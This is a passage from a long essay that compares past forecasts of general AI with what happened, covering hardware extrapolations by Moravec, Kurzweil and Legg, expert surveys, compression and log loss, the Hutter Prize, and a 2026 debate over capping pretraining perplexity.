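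Formal models of intelligence most plausibly had a direct influence on the decision to pretrain on prediction. Sutskever, who had moved from AlexNet to OpenAI, explained learning from unlabelled data in terms of Kolmogorov complexity in a 2023 lecture. He traced this thinking to 2016, two years before the first GPT model. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion with that model's developers, also links their view of pretraining as compression to Solomonoff induction. The theory may therefore have made some of the people involved more confident that better prediction was worth pursuing. But researchers had been training neural networks to predict the next word since the early 2000s, and Pachocki, in his own post, cites Shannon for the equivalence between prediction and compression.

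## Did other forecasters do better?

The theory-first researchers mostly misjudged where progress would come from. That counts against their method only if people using other methods did better, and almost everybody has found AI hard to forecast. Forecasting general AI also means predicting both which methods will work and when it will arrive. Several forecasters got one roughly right and the other wrong.

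Timing is harder to score because people disagree about whether general AI has already arrived. In 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun. Legg, by then chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, thought this was premature, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his *Financial Times* interview. A forecast of 2025 might therefore be correct or a few years early.

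### Extrapolating from hardware

Forecasters could do without a theory of intelligence by estimating how much computing the brain does and when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec took this approach in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starting with the retina. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10⁹ instructions a second to match the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He then extended the trend in computing costs and concluded that home computers would reach this speed before 2030.

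They did. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a home-computer graphics card released in 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second. It cost $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, the price Moravec had in mind.

Moravec's estimate for the brain was much less certain than the trend in computer speed. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of brain cells instead and got a figure a hundred times higher. But Moravec thought computers were doubling in speed every year, and at that pace a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

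Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection in the same exchange. He argued that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Researchers in other fields thought their programs were limited by how much they knew, which faster computers would not fix. Moravec replied that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". His reply has held up well, as DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on about six terabytes of text.

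Moravec also expected programs to learn most of their content from examples. Big computers "at the factory" would do the training, and manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way, although Moravec underestimated how much computation training would take. The largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations, which would take a computer running at his estimate of human-level speed about 32,000 years. The factory machines he imagined might be a thousand times faster than a robot's own computer, but they would still need about 32 years.

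He wrongly expected developers to wait for cheap hardware rather than pay for expensive machines. He asked why anyone would devote a scarce machine worth $20 million to making a single imitation person when real people were plentiful and cheap to employ. His own point about copying suggests why developers didn't wait. A company that trains one expensive model can sell the model's services to millions of customers.

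Moravec's expected route to general AI was also some way off. He thought commercial robots would repeat the evolution of the brain from the bottom up, and told his critics that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior" for controlling them. He compared the progress of computers to a rising flood that had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving, with hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. Computers have since learned to prove theorems, but they could hold a conversation well before they could tidy a kitchen.

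The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar extrapolation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019. Graphics cards at that price were still at least a hundred times too slow that year. His prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has done better. In that test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging messages. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil had a longer and harder test in mind, so this result doesn't quite settle whether his prediction has come true. He also expected engineers to copy the brain's methods from detailed scans, but scans contributed almost nothing to language models.

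### Legg's dates

Legg combined the hardware trend with an argument about algorithms. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the December 2009 post in which he described his turn toward neuroscience, he gave a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, with a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

Legg based his hardware argument on fifty years of records for the fastest supercomputers. He expected the top machine to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. Frontier was the first to officially pass 10¹⁸, in 2022. By 2024 the largest AI data centres could reach about 10²⁰, though only in the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks.

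Legg argued that neuroscience offers hints about which designs can work, and that each hint greatly shrinks the space of designs a builder has to search. For example, many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general AI, yet experiments suggested that the brain uses a form of it, temporal-difference learning. He was right that reinforcement learning would matter. But the transformer owes little to neuroscience, and he did not foresee how much a network could learn just from predicting text.

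In the comments below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman questioned the narrow range. He argued that other clever people with similar knowledge disagreed, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he was 90% confident in an 18-year window. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had similar estimates, but acknowledged that this was quite likely selection bias. By a 2011 interview he had become less certain about the end of the range, giving a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

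On the last day of 2011 he added a shorter-term forecast. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems it had not met before. No single system fitted that description at the end of 2019, although separate programs had learned each of the skills. The closest match came in May 2022, when DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It was more than two years late and could not process sound.

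Legg's main forecast is still open. He now distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can, from full AGI, which can also do things like devise new scientific theories. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, the same year and odds as in 2011. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In 2009 he also predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did, and by Brockman's standard he is now one of those sceptics.

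### What the surveys found

Legg was far from the consensus. In 2006, researchers voted on forecasts at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of the field. The attendees included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 people who voted on the earliest that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose more than 50 years, 41% chose never, and only 7% chose a date within 25 years.

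People who worked directly on general AI were more optimistic. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on general AI. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040. At the same conference two years later, nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts (2018). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend such conferences are probably unusually optimistic about dates, but in this case the bias brought their forecasts closer to the truth.

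Respondents to the AGI-09 questionnaire did not anticipate the technical route that AI took. The questionnaire listed neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamics and a design integrating several of these. A strong majority preferred the integrated design. No single technique had more than a few supporters, and probability theory had the most. A language model with a search engine and a calculator is arguably an integrated design, though a single trained network provides most of its abilities.

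Their views on money look even worse. Goertzel and colleagues also asked what would happen if general AI research received $100 billion a year (a typo turned this into $1 billion on some forms). Respondents moved their expected dates by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several thought so much money would slow the field down. One said that AGI "requires more theoretical study than real investment". So people well beyond Hutter's circle also hoped for a theoretical shortcut. Companies have since spent more than $100 billion a year on AI data centres, and much of the progress came from training runs that required spending on that scale.

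Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could pick any number.

| Approach | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
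| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody has discovered yet | 32.5% |
| Systems built on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

Solomonoff induction belongs to algorithmic complexity theory, so these experts preferred neural networks to the formal theory by about two to one. They did better than the theory-first researchers, but their preference was hardly prescient, because AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest a few weeks before the first respondents answered. Neural networks succeeded in combination with fast hardware and large datasets, and Müller and Bostrom don't report how many people picked all three. If the choices were unrelated, about one in twenty would have.

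The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050. The most-cited researchers were evidently no closer to Legg's dates than other respondents. Dates also did not differ noticeably between respondents who favoured different approaches, which suggests that few of them based their dates on a view of how general AI would be achieved.

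### Why deep learning came as a surprise

The best-known explanation is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten the rest by a large margin. Researchers nevertheless worked as if computing power were fixed, in which case the way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This helps during a typical project, but then much faster computers arrive. Many chess specialists had spent years encoding human understanding of the game, and Sutton describes their dismay when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search.

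Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" seven years after AlexNet, so it explains the deep learning boom in hindsight. It did better as a forecast of the following years, at least on compute. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and developers then increased training compute enormously. But language models also absorb a vast amount of human knowledge from text, and Sutton said in a 2025 interview that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

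His advice would not have given anyone in 2005 a reason to choose neural networks over AIXI, because universal search and MC-AIXI-CTW are also general methods that benefit from more computation, though too slowly. Applying the lesson in advance requires knowing how quickly each general method improves with scale, and nobody had measured this.

The essayist gwern explains in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* why nobody had done better. When computers are slow and data scarce, a researcher can always get better results by building in knowledge of the problem. The most general methods therefore look worst early on and attract little money or talent. Their poor record makes the next researcher even less likely to try them at scale. Supercomputers could have run impressive neural networks years earlier, but finding designs that worked took countless failed attempts, and nobody would pay to run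 those on a supercomputer. The cycle ended when one cheap graphics card became powerful enough to set records.

Other evidence fits gwern's account. Moravec noted that AI programs ran on about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. The transformer's advantage over older networks also grows with scale, so a small test would have understated it. But gwern's account can excuse any failure. Supporters of every neglected method can say that it only needs a bigger computer, and most of them will be wrong. gwern concedes that the early enthusiasts for neural networks had no compelling answer to sceptics, and asks which graph people should have believed at the time. He credits Moravec with foreseeing the outcome, which is too generous given Moravec's low opinion of neural networks for robots.

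People misjudged how machines would learn meaning, as well as compute. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), the journalist Robert Wright describes the assumption, common in 1983, that engineers would have to explicitly build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine. Language models instead start without even a dictionary and develop a representation of meaning while learning to predict the next word. Someone who accepted every hardware projection in 1983 could still have failed to foresee this.

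Yudkowsky said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023 that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected the technology to get, and that he had been wrong about how far adding layers to transformers would go. His defenders say he was wrong only about timing, because his main complaint about neural networks had always been that nobody could understand them well enough to make them safe. But his error went beyond timing. In 2008 he had also expected general AI to come mainly from deep insights about architecture, and the transformer is a fairly simple architecture that became powerful through scale.

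In discussions published in 2021, Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the same events. He argued that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position was, because a few simple designs had produced such general abilities. This argument has some merit, since Hanson had firmly dismissed learning from raw data. But the models got their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that an AI would have to inherit what people already know. Both can find support in the result, partly because neither had predicted what a large network trained on text would be able to do.

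### Forecasts since the route became clear

By 2025 the technical path to more capable AI was fairly clear, but forecasters still misjudged how fast progress would be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading "in six months" from them as six to eighteen months.

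Todd's own forecast was also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. He had guessed that progress would fall halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it, but the fast trend continued. He had also misread benchmark scores. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

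The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a very small, biased sample. The results are also consistent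 with Todd's finding, since most of the five claims came from people in the industry and had short deadlines.

### Route and timing compared

| Forecast | Expected route | Route in hindsight | Expected date | Timing so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter, 2003–2012 | Approximations of AIXI, meeting practical work halfway | Mostly wrong | None | Cannot be scored |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Deep insight into the design of minds | Mostly wrong | None | Cannot be scored |
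| Moravec, 1998 | Learning robots, on cheap hardware | Right about learning and compute, wrong about robots | Hardware before 2030 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Methods copied from the brain, on cheap hardware | Right about compute, wrong about brain scans | Turing test by 2029 | Close or right |
| AI@50, 2006 | No comparable question | Cannot be scored | Over 50 years or never (82%) | Probably far too late |
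| AGI-09, 2009 | Integrated designs | Mostly wrong | Turing test by 2040 | Too late |
| Legg, 2009 | Machine learning with hints from neuroscience | Half right | 2025 to 2028 | Close |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Cognitive science first, neural networks fourth | Half right | 2040 | Probably too late |
| Sutton, 2019 | General methods and more compute | Mostly right, but late to the question | None | Cannot be scored |

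The people who extrapolated hardware trends did best on timing. Before 2012, nobody in the table predicted the route AI would take well, including the theory-first researchers. The theory-first researchers look worse on timing mainly because they gave no dates.

These scores depend on how generously one describes a route afterwards. Legg looks right if the route is described as "machine learning", but the technique he named first in 2009, deep belief networks, soon fell out of use. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could select every option and be sure of including the approach that succeeded. Hindsight also makes some remarks stand out. Moravec's line about terabytes of knowledge sounds prophetic now, but it was one sentence in a reply that went on to recommend evolving robots in stages.

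Selective memory also distorts the comparison. People still quote Moravec and Legg because their dates look good, but few remember that Ben Goertzel, a prominent AGI researcher and co-author of the AGI-09 survey, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Three years later he said he had seven years left, with the caveat that it was ten years "if we really tried" (The New Atlantis, 2009). With enough forecasts spread over a century, some will fall within a few years of the right date by luck.

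A forecast can also be right even if its reasoning is wrong. In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued against Moravec that a machine need not use computing power the way a brain does, so the brain's total is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. His argument is sound, but the forecasts came close anyway. One possible reason, implied by gwern's account, is that researchers could find working methods only once experiments on the necessary scale became cheap, whatever that scale was. In that case, the hardware trend was a good guide to timing even though the brain comparison was a poor way to estimate the computing power required.

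Intermediate predictions that can be checked help separate skill from luck. Legg predicted a supercomputer speed for 2020 that was reached in 2022, and a simple general system for 2019 that arrived, more or less, in 2022 with Gato. Both came only two or three years late, which is better evidence for his method than one accurate date that could have been luck. This supports his sense of the pace of progress more than his reasons for it, because Gato was a transformer and owed little to the neuroscience he had been reading.

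## Do language models vindicate the theory after all?

Language models may have come to resemble Solomonoff induction, though nobody derived them from it. Pretraining minimises log loss on text, which amounts to compressing the text, and in the formal theory ideal prediction and ideal compression are the same thing. As networks got better at compressing human writing, they also learned to translate, write software and prove theorems. Someone who took Hutter's writing on compression seriously in 2006 could say they roughly expected this. Pachocki now describes AI similarly, as a set of methods for harnessing the intelligence that comes from "training a compressor" on a very large amount of data.

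### From log loss to file size

The link between prediction and compression is exact. Raschka explains log loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, each given the words before it. The surprises are 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits, which total 10 bits, so the log loss is 2.5 bits a word.

Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store the sentence in a file of almost the same length as that total. The sender starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives every possible first word a stretch as wide as its probability. The stretch for "I" is 1/16 wide. The sender divides it among the possible second words in the same way and continues to the last word, whose stretch is 1/16 × 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/1,024 wide. Any number inside that stretch identifies the sentence, and the sender can choose one that takes at most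 11 binary digits to write. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and reads off the words. Ordinary text storage uses 8 bits for each of the 23 characters, or 184 bits.

In a long file the odd extra digit makes no difference, and the compressed size depends only on the loss:

$$\text{size in bytes} \approx \frac{1.44 \times L \times T}{8}$$

T is the number of tokens and L is the log loss in natural logarithms, which the factor of 1.44 converts to bits. DeepMind's scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, or 2.80 bits per token. Chinchilla's training text averaged about 4.3 bytes per token, so a gigabyte of similar text has about 233 million tokens and should compress to about 82 megabytes. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinchilla compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 83 megabytes. The close match is partly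 luck, because the Wikipedia text differs from the training text.

So far this is Shannon's information theory, which requires no account of intelligence. Solomonoff added a standard for how well any computable method could do. His predictor needs at most ℓ more bits to encode a sequence of any length than a program that is ℓ bits long. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the guarantee is meaningless for a single gigabyte of text, because the excess it allows is far larger than the text itself.

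### The Hutter Prize

In August 2006 Hutter offered €50,000 for better compression of the first 100 million characters of Wikipedia. According to web3.lu's *Compressing Human Knowledge*, entrants originally had to beat a file of 18,324,887 bytes and earned €500 for each percent of improvement. *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (Bowery, 2020) announced a text ten times as long and a fund of €500,000. The prize uses file size because anyone can measure it, whereas people disagree about how to measure intelligence. A compressor that has learned grammar saves space on word endings, and one that has learned some geography saves space on "France" after "Paris is the capital of".

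Two rules shaped the entries. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, since otherwise an entrant could store Wikipedia inside the program. The program also has to finish in about 50 hours on one processor core, without a graphics card. At two bytes per parameter, a network of 55 million parameters, which is smaller than AlexNet, would by itself take up as much space as the present record allows. The time limit is even more restrictive, because it leaves about 180 microseconds per character, enough for a network of perhaps a few million parameters if it also has to learn as it runs.

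Winning entries have therefore combined the forecasts of many small statistical models, often using a small neural network to weight them. The Hutter Prize rules also let entrants tune a program to this one file, even if it fails on every other file. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the prize's own page, puts the record at about 110 megabytes, held by the eighth winners, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll. An older version of the organisers' FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives 116 megabytes, so the record size has fallen by about 5%. The organisers have paid out €29,945 in total.

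*hutter prize*, an essay on gwern's website, calls the contest impeccable in theory but "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". It proposes testing on text written after a cut-off date and letting each entrant build on the current champion's predictions, so that no one has to repeat the same computation. The criticism seems right, and it applies to the theory as well as the contest. Hutter picked the objective that worked but adopted rules that excluded the successful method. The time limit was a practical choice, but the size rule came straight from Kolmogorov complexity, which counts every bit of a program.

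### Compressing pictures with a language model

Delétang and colleagues, who included Hutter and Veness, tested large models without those limits. They prepared a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and recorded speech, and fed the data to the language models in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Pictures | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
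|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for pictures) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

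Chinchilla compressed pictures better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although DeepMind had trained it on text. Nobody adjusted its parameters during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each piece as it processed it. This is the paper's best evidence for something like universal prediction. The experiment could easily have failed, since the small transformer made pictures and speech more than twice as large. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia.

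The comparison with Solomonoff, whose theory favours short programs, can still hold despite the last column if we count another way, which Delétang and colleagues mention but found impractical to test. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and training program. The sender encodes each passage using the network as it stands, then both train their copies on that passage before moving on, so nobody has to send the parameters. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens, at 2.80 bits each, come to about 490 gigabytes, or 8% of the original six terabytes. The true total would be somewhat higher, because a network predicts badly early in training. The training program adds almost nothing. Counted this way, a large language model is a short description of a great deal of human writing, and developers have made the description shorter by using bigger networks.

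### Networks trained on random programs

The earlier toy case also makes the resemblance to Solomonoff induction precise. Its three programs had prior weights in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. If a network trains on sequences from these programs, mixed in that ratio, then out of every nine sequences that begin 1, 1, eight continue with 1 and one continues with 0. The network minimises its log loss by giving 1 a probability of 8/9. Solomonoff induction gives the same probability, but the network does so without listing any programs.

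A network that minimises log loss over a mixture of sources generally behaves like a Bayesian predictor whose prior is that mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to make the mixture universal in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs for a simple universal machine, ran each one for a limited time, and trained LSTMs and transformers on the output. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the team also skewed the sampling, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that the mixture remains universal under this skewed sampling if mild conditions hold.

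Measuring how close a network gets to the ideal requires sources for which the best predictions can be computed. The researchers used random trees of the kind that context tree weighting averages over, up to 24 symbols deep. Context tree weighting is optimal for these sources, and the largest LSTM and the largest transformer matched it on 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols. It is also the predictor inside MC-AIXI-CTW, and the networks learned to match it through gradient descent, without anyone programming in the averaging rule. Larger networks did better throughout, and large transformers trained on random programs carried over some of what they had learned to other tasks.

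Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that training on such data leads to Solomonoff induction in the limit, if the network can represent the answer and training can find it. They called these assumptions "unrealistic". Language models also depart from the set-up because they train on Web pages. A page's weight depends on how often people write something like it, and many common texts are far from simple. The theorem implies that a model trained on the Web will approximate a mixture of the sources that produced the Web, which is much narrower than a mixture of everything computable.

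Coming close to the ideal on average may not be enough either. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens to Solomonoff's guarantee if a predictor's log loss is slightly above the minimum. Call the excess η bits. For a source μ, the ideal's total error has a ceiling proportional to its complexity K(μ). For the approximation, the ceiling is proportional to

$$K(\mu) + \eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$$

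and Li and Teng proved that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Take an opening passage to which the ideal gives a probability of one in a million, and replace the next 1,000 predictions after it with coin tosses. The average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits, because the passage hardly ever comes up. But a source that always begins with that passage now meets a predictor that guesses at random 1,000 times in a row. Each extra bit of complexity can double the damage.

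The added error is only about η when averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weight. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models score well on benchmarks but still fail badly on rare tasks, and why it is worth making extra training data for those tasks. A real network can meet their condition only for a limited length of text or a narrower class of sources, because every computable predictor gets some computable sequence wrong for ever, as Legg's argument about opposite bits showed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg for the stronger claim that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties.

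### A preference for simple functions

The network itself may supply a preference for simplicity if the training data do not. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued this in 2023, in reply to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learners do equally well on unseen examples when their performance is averaged over every possible labelling of the data. Readers often conclude from them that each problem needs its own specialised learner.

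Goldblum's group pointed out that the average is over labellings that almost never occur. At most one in 1,024 random strings of bits can be shortened by ten bits, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. A learner biased toward simple patterns can therefore do well on nearly everything people care about. In the group's experiments, networks designed for images could compress tables of data unrelated to images. Language models assigned higher probability to number sequences produced by simpler arithmetic expressions, and even untrained networks with random parameters tended to generate repetitive strings.

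Chris Mingard and colleagues measured the preference directly in a 2025 paper, using functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a network trains on 64 of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data perfectly. A network that chose one of these functions at random would, on average, be right on half of the remaining combinations, which is no better than guessing.

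Mingard's group drew random parameters many times and recorded which function each network computed. They estimated a function's complexity by how much a gzip-like compressor could shorten its list of outputs. Any given simple function came up vastly more often than any given complex one. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles and the chance of hitting any particular one roughly halves, so each level of complexity has roughly the same total probability. When they combined this measured prior with how well each kind of function fits the data, they could predict quite accurately what gradient descent would find.

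This is the most striking parallel in the literature, because Solomonoff's rule also halves the weight with each bit. But the networks' preference for simple functions depended on the spread of their initial parameters. When Mingard's group increased that spread, small changes to the input had large effects on the output. The preference became too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions, and the trained networks did poorly on new inputs even when the target was simple. Engineers had settled on good initial values because they made training work. The experiment also covers only lists of 128 answers, which are far simpler than a model of English.

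### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 the idea that compression measures intelligence became part of a policy proposal. When presenting OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal.

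A report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, listed the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The last column below applies the file-size formula to a million tokens of OpenAI's code.

| Log loss (natural logarithms) | What appeared | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 179 kB |
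| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning | 164 kB |
| Below 0.80 | Major abilities in hacking and advanced mathematics | Under 144 kB |
| About 0.76 | Solving mathematical problems that had long been open | 137 kB |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, and nobody has a test for it | 123 to 126 kB |

A model that settles open problems saves 27 kilobytes per million tokens compared with GPT-4. Nobody could have guessed the difference in ability from the sizes. Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. The last row supports his remark, because Pachocki did not name the next ability even when he had the rest of the table. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. He thought tiny improvements near it might bring large leaps in ability.

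Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that o1 falls between them, with almost the same loss and a score of 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.90) but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

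Kaplan also thought developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argued that changes to training could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might disagree about whether a new way of splitting text into tokens counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a start that others could amend.

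Kaplan still worried that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. He would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Both sides accept that loss measures something important, but the figures for o1 and o3 count against the simple version of the vindication, in which intelligence requires only better compression. A supporter of AIXI could reply that AIXI always combined a predictor with a reward-seeking planner, and that reinforcement learning could be the planner. The parallel is loose, because AIXI plans by searching through possible futures, while reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of the same network that makes the predictions. The reply also makes the theory suspiciously easy to reconcile with the evidence,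 since gains from lower loss can be credited to the predictor and any other gains to the planner.

### A theory that networks contradicted

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematics of learning from examples, was less accommodating. Its central question is how much worse a trained model will do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose training picks one model from a set H after seeing n examples. With probability 1 − δ, the gap in error rate is at most

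$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A larger set of models is more likely to contain one that fits the training data by luck. A network with 1.65 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, can take 2 to the power of 26.4 million forms. With 50,000 training pictures, the formula allows a gap of about 1,350 percentage points between the error rate on the training data and the error rate on new data. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound provides no guarantee. Many people concluded that a network should be small relative to its data.

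In a study published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network of that size on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories. The network learned all 50,000 training labels and classified about 86% of new pictures correctly, or 89% with the usual methods for preventing overfitting. The researchers then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same design again. It still learned all the labels, but it classified only about 10% of new pictures correctly, which is chance. In a similar test on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels.

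The same problem affects every guarantee that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples, because any such guarantee has to cover both runs. The gap in the second run was 90 points, so no such guarantee can put the gap in the first run below 90 points. The theorems were correct, but people had wrongly treated the absence of a guarantee as a forecast of failure.

One repair is to measure simplicity, replacing the size of the whole set with the length of the shortest description of the particular network that training produced. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points on CIFAR-10 would require a description of about 1,400 bits or fewer. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, including Goldblum, compressed trained networks far enough to guarantee an error rate of at most about 58% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. This was an advance, and it fits Mingard's measurements.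 But it came ten years after AlexNet, and the guaranteed error rate was still several times the networks' actual error rate.

### Explaining a success after it happens

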